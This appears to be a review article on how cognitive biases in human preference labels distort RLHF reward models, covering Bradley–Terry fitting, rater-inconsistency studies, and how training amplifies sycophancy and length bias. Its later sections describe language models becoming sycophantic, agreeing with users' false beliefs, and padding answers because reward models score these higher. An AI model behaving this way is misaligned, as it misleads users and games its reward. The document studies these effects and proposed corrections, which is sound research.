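# Training reward models on preference data distorted by cognitive biases: why fixed down-weighting fails

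## How rater choices become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score each answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length introduction to the method, describes it as an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

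Raters make random mistakes, but they also share cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment that push many people in the same direction. When a bias leads most raters to choose the worse of two answers, a reward model that fits their choices gives that answer the higher score. One possible remedy is to give suspect comparisons less weight. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on comparisons in which the biased answer usually won. It tried constant weights, random weights and weights computed separately for each comparison, and only the last kind helped. The reason lies in how a choice becomes a score.

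### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a user's question, and a rater marks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without ties in Anthropic's early work. Little of this detail reaches the reward model, because almost everyone reduces the rankings to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. A prompt with two answers labeled this way is called a preference pair.

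A preference label is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The pair also doesn't record the rater's reasons, so a careful choice and a hasty one look the same in the data.

Developers then train the reward model on a large set of preference pairs. They usually take a language model and add a small layer so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.

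In the last stage, the reward model stays fixed and training changes the language model, which is called the policy. Horter and colleagues trained theirs with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the policy and calculates a baseline from their scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. According to *DeepDiver* (2025), answers that score above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. Raters take no part in this stage, so they can't correct the reward model if it ranks two answers in the wrong order.

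### The Bradley–Terry model and β

Fitting rewards to choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that a judge picks *a* over *b* at p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). An item three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four. If one writes the strength as e raised to the power β·r, where r is the reward, and simplifies, the formula becomes

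P(a chosen over b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rationality parameter β multiplies this difference. With a reward gap of 1, the formula predicts that raters choose the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1, but only 52% of the time at β = 0.1.

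To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the rewards predict the labels. For one preference pair it is

loss = −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

The table works through the case of two answers whose rewards differ by 1.

| β | Chance that a rater chooses the better answer | Loss if the rater chose it | Loss if the rater chose the worse one |
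|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

At β = 5, a label that contradicts the rewards produces a large loss, and training will change the rewards to remove the contradiction. At β = 0.1, the loss is almost the same whether the label agrees with the rewards or contradicts them, so the label is weak evidence.

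Researchers introduced β to represent random error. It comes from a family of choice models known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the chance of picking an option grows exponentially with the option's value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that choices in such a model are completely random when β is zero and become perfect as β approaches infinity. A low β would suit tired raters or a difficult comparison, but few projects have measured it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by a rule of thumb. They instead estimated β by giving people a known reward to aim for, collecting their choices, and finding the value that made those choices most probable.

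Lowering β for a comparison also lowers its weight in training. Training changes the rewards in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the slope of the loss. For a single preference pair, the slope has size β·σ(−β·gap), where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. When the two rewards are equal, the slope is β/2, so a label with β = 0.1 pushes them apart a tenth as strongly as a label with β = 1. A label with β = 0 has no effect. Horter and colleagues describe their method as a reweighting of observations.

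β acts like an ordinary weight only when the reward gap is near zero. When the chosen answer leads by 10, the slope is about 0.00005 at β = 1 but still about 0.027 at β = 0.1. A label with a low β has a weaker effect at first but keeps widening the gap for much longer, which is part of the reason why using one low β for every comparison cannot correct for a biased majority.

### Cognitive bias and random error

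The Linda problem is a well-known demonstration of a cognitive bias, and it has the form of a preference pair: a prompt, two answers and a choice. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy major who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Even so, 85% of the students chose it, and the order of the statements made no difference.

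Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda does not resemble a typical bank teller, but she seems more like a feminist bank teller. They called this shortcut the representativeness heuristic and the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no mistake. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had another 119 people rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives little reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher.

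Training in statistics helped, and 36% of 64 graduate students with several statistics courses committed the fallacy on the same rating task. Medical expertise did not help internists, who broke the rule 91% of the time on average when ranking the symptoms a patient was likely to have.

Later work found the effect again, but not always at this strength. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement version to students in California, and 58% of those who answered alone and without a reward got it wrong. The figure fell to 33% among students offered four dollars for the correct answer, and to 10% among those who could also discuss it in groups of three. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study that reproduced the effect for Linda but not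 for a second character, James. The fall from 58% to 33% matters for a reward model because it changes the majority answer from wrong to correct.

Independent random errors, by contrast, cancel out with enough data. Suppose that 100 raters compare two answers with a reward gap of 1, and that each errs independently, as the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 assumes. About 73 will choose the better answer, and the chance that the worse one wins or ties the vote is below one in 100,000. If the raters are much noisier, with β = 0.1, 100 votes are too few to identify the better answer reliably, but 10,000 are enough. About 5,250 will go to the better answer, and a majority for the worse one is again almost impossible.

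If 100 raters answered the Linda problem as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, about 85 would choose the wrong statement. With 10,000 raters, about 8,500 would, so more data would only make the wrong result look more certain.

If β is not negative, the formula gives the answer with the higher reward at least an even chance of winning. No such β lets correct rewards predict a vote of 85 to 15 for the worse answer, so a model that fits this vote must give the worse answer the higher reward.

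*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the same gap in the theory with a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A Boltzmann model with a known reward treats each day's choice as independent, so it still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. People's choices, both good and mistaken, are more consistent than the model predicts.

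### The preference behind the choice

Correcting a rater's choice makes sense only if that choice can differ from the rater's true preference. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people hold true preferences and that a cognitive bias can obscure them in the preferences they express. On this view, the reward model should learn the choice a rater would make after careful reasoning. That choice is the ground-truth answer, and the one the bias favors is the biased answer.

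The Linda problem provides decent evidence that a person's choice can differ from their own judgment on reflection. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's untrained subjects did not try to defend their choice when the experimenters discussed it with them. One accepted that the rule was valid but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of 24 physicians did not defend their errors either when told about them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that thinking aloud made adults less likely to commit the fallacy when they judged descriptions of people, but not when they judged the odds in a game with poker chips. The effects of money and discussion in the study by Charness and colleagues also support this distinction between choice and considered judgment.

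However, reconsidering a choice does not always correct it. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument about Linda next to the argument from resemblance, and 65% found the latter more convincing. The kind of careful reasoning that Horter and colleagues need is therefore an ideal that some raters would not reach even with time to think.

In the Linda problem, a law of probability settles which answer is right. Most of the comparisons that RLHF relies on, such as those between two poems or two ways of breaking bad news, have no such rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that these choices reflect a fixed preference at all, since people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Horter and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases and treating the option marked in the dataset as correct, or as least biased,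 as the ground truth.

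## How cognitive biases change the labels raters give

Horter and colleagues simulated a bias instead of collecting labels from real raters. They marked the biased answer as the chosen one in three pairs out of four. They suggest that real labels are distorted by anchoring, the pull of a first impression on later judgments, and by framing effects, in which wording changes a judgment although the facts stay the same, but this is a conjecture for preference labels. Other researchers have measured raters directly, though often through scores for single answers or prompts, and their results show how large some biases are and whether raters share them.

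### Answers without a settled opinion

A rater who has no opinion still has to give an answer, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that the labels used to train reward models often have the same problem.

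Raters' responses can be placed on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are judgments that raters put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These carry some information, but a different wording or occasion could produce a different judgment. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across wordings. Measurement failures, such as misread tasks, form a separate category.

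A single response isn't enough to show where it belongs on the spectrum, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking again under changed conditions. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or compare a rater's responses to several items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, two scores count as consistent if they are within about 15 points. These tests don't detect differences in how raters interpret a word. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while measuring different things.

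Ghafouri and colleagues ran the first test on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They looked for pairs of very similar prompts where the same person had scored the answers. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in their main count, and in 55% of a larger pool of nearly 44,000 pairs. In 44 cases, a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt, with an average difference of 35 points.

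| Type of response | Cases | Example of one rater's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

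The counts depend on the researchers' judgment. They treated a case as a non-attitude when they could not think of any plausible preference about the content, which is why they put every greeting in that category. A careless rater could produce the same scores. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the table does not show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

### Wording effects that cancel and wording effects that don't

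For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (the most harmful). The raters judged requests to an AI, not its answers, so the data show how people judge harm but not how they choose between two replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues included three pairs of prompts, and considered the two prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. In 17% of comparisons, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

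The averages are more informative for a reward model. For two differently worded questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the mean scores were 48 and 49. Some raters found the first wording more harmful and others the second, so the differences canceled out. The reactor prompts had a similar share of large differences, 24%, but their means were 80 and 65. Here the wording shifted raters' scores in the same direction, so adding raters would not remove the gap. The gap may not be an error, because a single researcher decided that the requests were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably find an explicit mention of ignored alarms more worrying.

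### Inconsistent raters and milder judgments

Inconsistency could still be harmless if unstable raters were just as strict on average as stable ones. To check, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater:

ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores.

A rater with a ratio well below 1 gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm score was −0.65, so the less consistent raters were more permissive as a group.

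However, the ratio is an imperfect measure of unstable opinion because PluriHarms contains both mild and severe prompts on the same theme. A rater who tells them apart can get a higher ratio than one who rates them all 80, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been more discerning. The data also do not show that the stricter group was right.

Filtering out inconsistent raters has a smaller effect than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They say it shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters,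 draws from only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and draws from only the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% appears to add the two counts together.

Even 11% is probably higher than in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming to put 64% of them at the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale. A small shift in ratings easily flips a borderline label. Still, the result shows that the choice of raters can change the majority label as well as the amount of noise around it.

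Screening raters in advance would not solve this, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between them. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so whether filtering improves one is still unknown.

### Assertive wording and factual errors

The inconsistency studies show that labels are unstable but do not always identify a cause. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, isolated one cause by changing the tone of the answers. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate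 the true error rates.

| Style of answer | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out answers that refused the request. The crowdworkers marked too few errors in every style, and they ranked the styles by error rate in the opposite order to the researchers, who found the most errors in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and about a tenth of it for assertive ones.

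On average, raters' errors favor the assertive answer. The size of this advantage in a direct choice is unknown, because the raters scored quality without picking a winner. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, but good answers may also sound more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they describe their own labels as not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are of historical interest.

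An earlier part of the same study helps explain why such errors matter so little to a rater's overall score. Hosking and colleagues compared quality scores with ten kinds of error and found that refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors, which are harder to spot than refusals, had a much smaller effect. Longer answers also scored better until they became repetitive, and reward models are known to learn this bias.

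### A taste for familiar text

Raters also seem to favor text that reads the way text usually does. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements as truer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias. They measured how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, a language model without training on human feedback, assigns to its text. Their formula splits the reward that raters express into parts:

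r = r_true + α · log π + ε.

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, π is its probability under the base model, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and tested whether typicality predicted which answer raters found more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds that the more typical one got the higher helpfulness score were between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1. It would win about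 59 comparisons out of 100, compared with 50 if raters were unbiased.

This shared preference for conventional answers is modest, and part of it may not be a bias. Of two equally correct answers, the conventional one may be clearer or better organized, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, but Zhang and colleagues could not control for correctness there. GPT-4 labeled one of these datasets, so not all of the figures describe human raters.

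According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), typicality bias and related effects persist as preference datasets grow.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Some labels depend on what raters expect the AI to do later. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly but dangerous if it drives poorly, so two raters who want the same thing can choose different roads if they disagree about the car's skill.

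Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated driving in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. Before the task, one group watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove faster but legally in one clip and more cautiously in the other. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analyzed 46 in each group. They used only the choices made with extremely high confidence.

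People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clip more than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would give the more cautious responses 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw safe driving. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

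The direction of this effect depends on what raters have seen. If they all base their impression on the same unrepresentative demonstration, they will err in the same direction. If their experience with AI varies, some will be too cautious and others too trusting.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should take the AI's real limits into account, and a belief about the AI is not in itself a cognitive bias. They simulated labels for an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the agent never moved at random, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average score of 7.9, while labels from one who expected random moves 10% of the time led to 3.5. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the agent did move at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed it never did led to a score of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for labels based on the accurate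 belief.

### Order and anchoring

An order effect leads raters to favor whichever answer appears first, or last, regardless of its content. Ghafouri and colleagues define a test for this effect, in which raters see the same two answers in both orders, but they did not run the test on their datasets. Tversky and Kahneman found no order effect in the Linda problem.

Even a strong order effect need not change which answer most raters prefer if the order is random. Suppose the better answer leads by a reward gap of 1, which gives it 73% of the votes without any order effect, and coming first has the same effect as 1 more point of reward. The better answer then wins 88% of the votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, so the effect only adds noise. It becomes a systematic bias if one kind of answer always comes first, for example if the interface shows the newer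 model's answer on the left every time.

Anchoring can be harder to remove. Horter and colleagues describe a doctor who sees asthma in a patient's chart and then gives too little weight to signs of heart failure. If the chart is part of the prompt, every rater sees the same anchor, and shuffling the answers does not remove it. Anchoring could plausibly affect preference labels in this way, but the example does not measure the effect.

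A related effect, priming, has better evidence. Hosking and colleagues compared people who scored only the overall quality of an answer with people who first checked it for a list of errors. The second group's quality scores followed those errors more closely in almost every category. The instructions shifted everyone's attention in the same direction, and in this case that may well have improved the scores.

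### When a bias turns the majority

The harm a shared bias does depends on the size of the bias relative to the real difference between the answers. Let g be the amount by which the better answer's true reward exceeds the other's, and let b be the extra reward that raters wrongly give to the worse answer. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(better answer chosen) = σ(g − b).

If the bias toward the worse answer, b, is smaller than the quality gap, g, the better answer loses some votes but still gets the majority. A reward model that fits these votes underestimates the gap but ranks the two answers correctly. If b is larger than g, most raters choose the worse answer, and the reward model ranks it higher.

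Zhang and colleagues measured a typicality bias of about 0.35 to 0.39 on this scale for a difference of one standard deviation. This bias reverses the majority only when the better answer would otherwise have won fewer than about 60% of the votes. Many close calls meet that condition, such as the choice between two decent poems, where a wrong ranking lowers quality only slightly but may favor the conventional poem every time. The 85% majority for the wrong statement in the Linda problem requires b to exceed g by 1.7, and the three-to-one labels that Horter and colleagues simulated require b to exceed g by 1.1. Even if the true gap were close to zero, their simulated bias would be about three times as strong as the measured typicality effect.

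The table shows what happens to a better answer with a true lead of 1 when raters vote independently.

| Bias toward the worse answer (b) | Better answer wins a single vote | Wins a majority of 5 votes | Wins a majority of 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | over 99% |
| 0.35 | 66% | 78% | over 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.1 | 25% | 10% | under 1% |

With a bias of 0.35, a panel of five picks the worse answer nearly twice as often as an unbiased panel, but a larger panel corrects the mistake. With a bias of 2.1, a panel of five picks the better answer one time in ten, and a panel of 101 almost never does.

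## How a reward model learns a bias and training enlarges it

When a bias sways most raters, the reward model learns it and passes it on to the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze both steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when that belief is false. It often increases during training on human feedback, although that training is meant to make models more helpful.

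### From rater choices to a reward gap

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. Some answers agree, and others correct the mistake. Raters show which kind they favor only when they compare one of each, which Shapira and colleagues call a mixed pair.

For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. This is the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The log-odds are 0 if raters split evenly, about 1.1 if they choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time, and about −1.1 if they choose it 25% of the time. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average:

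B = average of log [P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen)].

Each answer counts in proportion to how often the original language model would write it.

In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in rewards. If some set of rewards can reproduce all of the raters' choice probabilities, the model is well specified. With unlimited data, the learned reward difference for each pair then equals the log-odds of the raters' choices. Averaging over the mixed pairs gives

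average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers = B.

The reward model therefore scores agreement higher on average exactly when B is positive. Setting β to a different positive constant rescales the difference in average score but doesn't change its sign.

Balancing the topics or opinions in the prompts does not remove the bias. B measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same debate. Shapira and colleagues suggest that B may be positive because raters like answers that sound supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but the researchers did not test this.

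Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward, because an answer that loses almost every comparison has very negative log-odds. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the correcting answers 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine ordinary answers and −4.6 for the fawning one, so their average, B, is about −0.09.

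Real choices may also not fit any set of rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the preferences form a cycle that no rewards can reproduce: answer b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. In this example B is 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average, by 0.07.

They also show how large B must be to rule out such a reversal. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and suppose all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The learned gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. B reaches that level if raters choose the agreeing answer about 55% of the time in every mixed pair.

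### From a reward gap to behavior

Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward while subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(k × reward).

Here k is the strength of optimization, equal to 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient. Shapira and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the raters' rationality. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

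The formula predicts how any behavior will change. Let g be 1 for answers that agree with a false belief and 0 for the rest. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward),

where both the covariance and the average refer to the original model's answers. A positive covariance means that agreeing answers tend to have larger exponential factors, and in that case training makes agreement more common.

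Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The original model agrees 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer three times out of four, the same ratio as in the labels Horter and colleagues simulated. The learned reward gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If the correcting answer has a reward of 0, the exponential factors at k = 1 are 3 for agreement and 1 for correction. The average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and the covariance is 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.32. Agreement therefore rises by 0.32 / 1.4, or about 23 percentage points, to 43%.

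The table gives the rate of agreement for the same starting point with different raters and stronger optimization.

| Strength k | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time | 55% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 17% | 23% | 43% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 41% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 65% | over 99% |

Strong optimization makes the policy favor the majority's choice far more often than the raters do. Large values of k are realistic. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, which corresponds to k = 25. At that strength, the formula turns a 55% preference among raters into 97% agreement, although real training may stop before it reaches the optimum.

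The amplification also depends on the original model, because reweighting cannot raise the probability of an answer that the model never gives. If the model always rejects a particular factual mistake, a biased reward cannot amplify agreement with it.

With more than two answers, the average reward gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. In the example with the fawning answers, the average gap is slightly negative, so very weak optimization reduces agreement. Above a k of about 0.1, agreement increases because training suppresses the fawning answers but favors the ordinary agreeing ones, which still score higher than the corrections. A few badly received agreeing answers therefore do little to prevent strong optimization from increasing agreement.

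Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N). If agreement has the higher reward in the two-answer example, the chance of selecting it is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. Because best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the answers, these chances are the same whether 51% or 75% of raters preferred agreement.

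### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive gaps are using factual questions to which a user had added a suggested answer or an objection such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. Three public reward models, all based on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

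The reward models gave correction a higher average score than agreement on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. That share was similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

These figures may overstate the preference for agreement itself. The two sets of instructions also changed the style of the answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake. Another prompt suggests that the model's favorite color is blue.

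The test of the second step is more convincing. Shapira and colleagues separated the prompts with a positive gap from those with a negative gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement increased on the positive-gap prompts and decreased on the negative-gap prompts, as the theory predicts. They also found that a version of that model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used relative of GRPO, was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This comparison is weaker evidence for the mechanism because it does not trace the increase to the reward gaps they measured.

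### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during policy training. They require that the policy agree with false beliefs no more often than the original model does. Of all the policies that satisfy this condition, they look for the one closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

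λ = max(0, (1/k) × log(M_agree / M_correct)).

M_agree and M_correct are the averages of e^(k × reward) over the original model's agreeing and correcting answers. In the two-answer example, λ equals the reward gap of 1.1, so the two rewards become equal and agreement returns to 20%. If the reward model already favors correction, λ is zero. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group, so the policy can still learn which corrections are clearest or most polite.

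This method prevents sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce it below the original level. Calculating λ for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one value for all prompts with false beliefs, which controls only the average level of sycophancy across them. They prove that their correction is the smallest one that works, but they did not train a model with it.

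Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is. They then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. To test the penalty, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user claiming to like or dislike each one. Best-of-N with the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while the penalized reward made it depend less. GPT-4 judged the tone of the feedback, so the measured improvement did not depend on the probe's own scores. The experiment did not establish whether the feedback remained as useful.

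The penalty depends on detecting when an answer endorses a user's belief, which is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse it softly through what it leaves out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. The formula also applies only when the belief is false, so developers must be able to tell false beliefs from true ones. Otherwise they would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right.

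### Length and formatting

The same two steps apply to features that are easier to detect, such as length. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer was chosen in three open datasets, and how closely a reward model's scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt. They trained policies with PPO and measured answer length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

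| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Correlation of reward with length | Average length before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question-and-answer site | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens |
| RLCD | Automatically generated | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens |

Human raters produced only the first set of labels, so the full range of 56–63% does not measure a human bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) cite the same range in *Patterning in Practice* as evidence that the problem begins in the data, which they try to correct by reweighting preference pairs.

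WebGPT had the smallest imbalance but the highest correlation. The two can differ because a correlation measures how consistently the reward follows length, not how much reward each extra word earns. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of the raters' choices, so it had learned little about quality. When little else affects the scores, even a weak preference for length can determine most of the ranking. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most training pairs and were confident mainly where length clearly favored one answer.

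"A Long Way to Go" compared answers of similar length before and after training to see how much of the improvement in reward came from length. Among these answers, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. When a formula that rewarded only length replaced the reward model, simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's about as often as they did after normal training. These judges may favor long answers themselves, so their preferences may reflect that bias as well as the quality of the policy.

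Balancing the data by length gave mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The reward model's accuracy dropped on all three datasets and fell to 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing. But on Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers that the simulated judges preferred.

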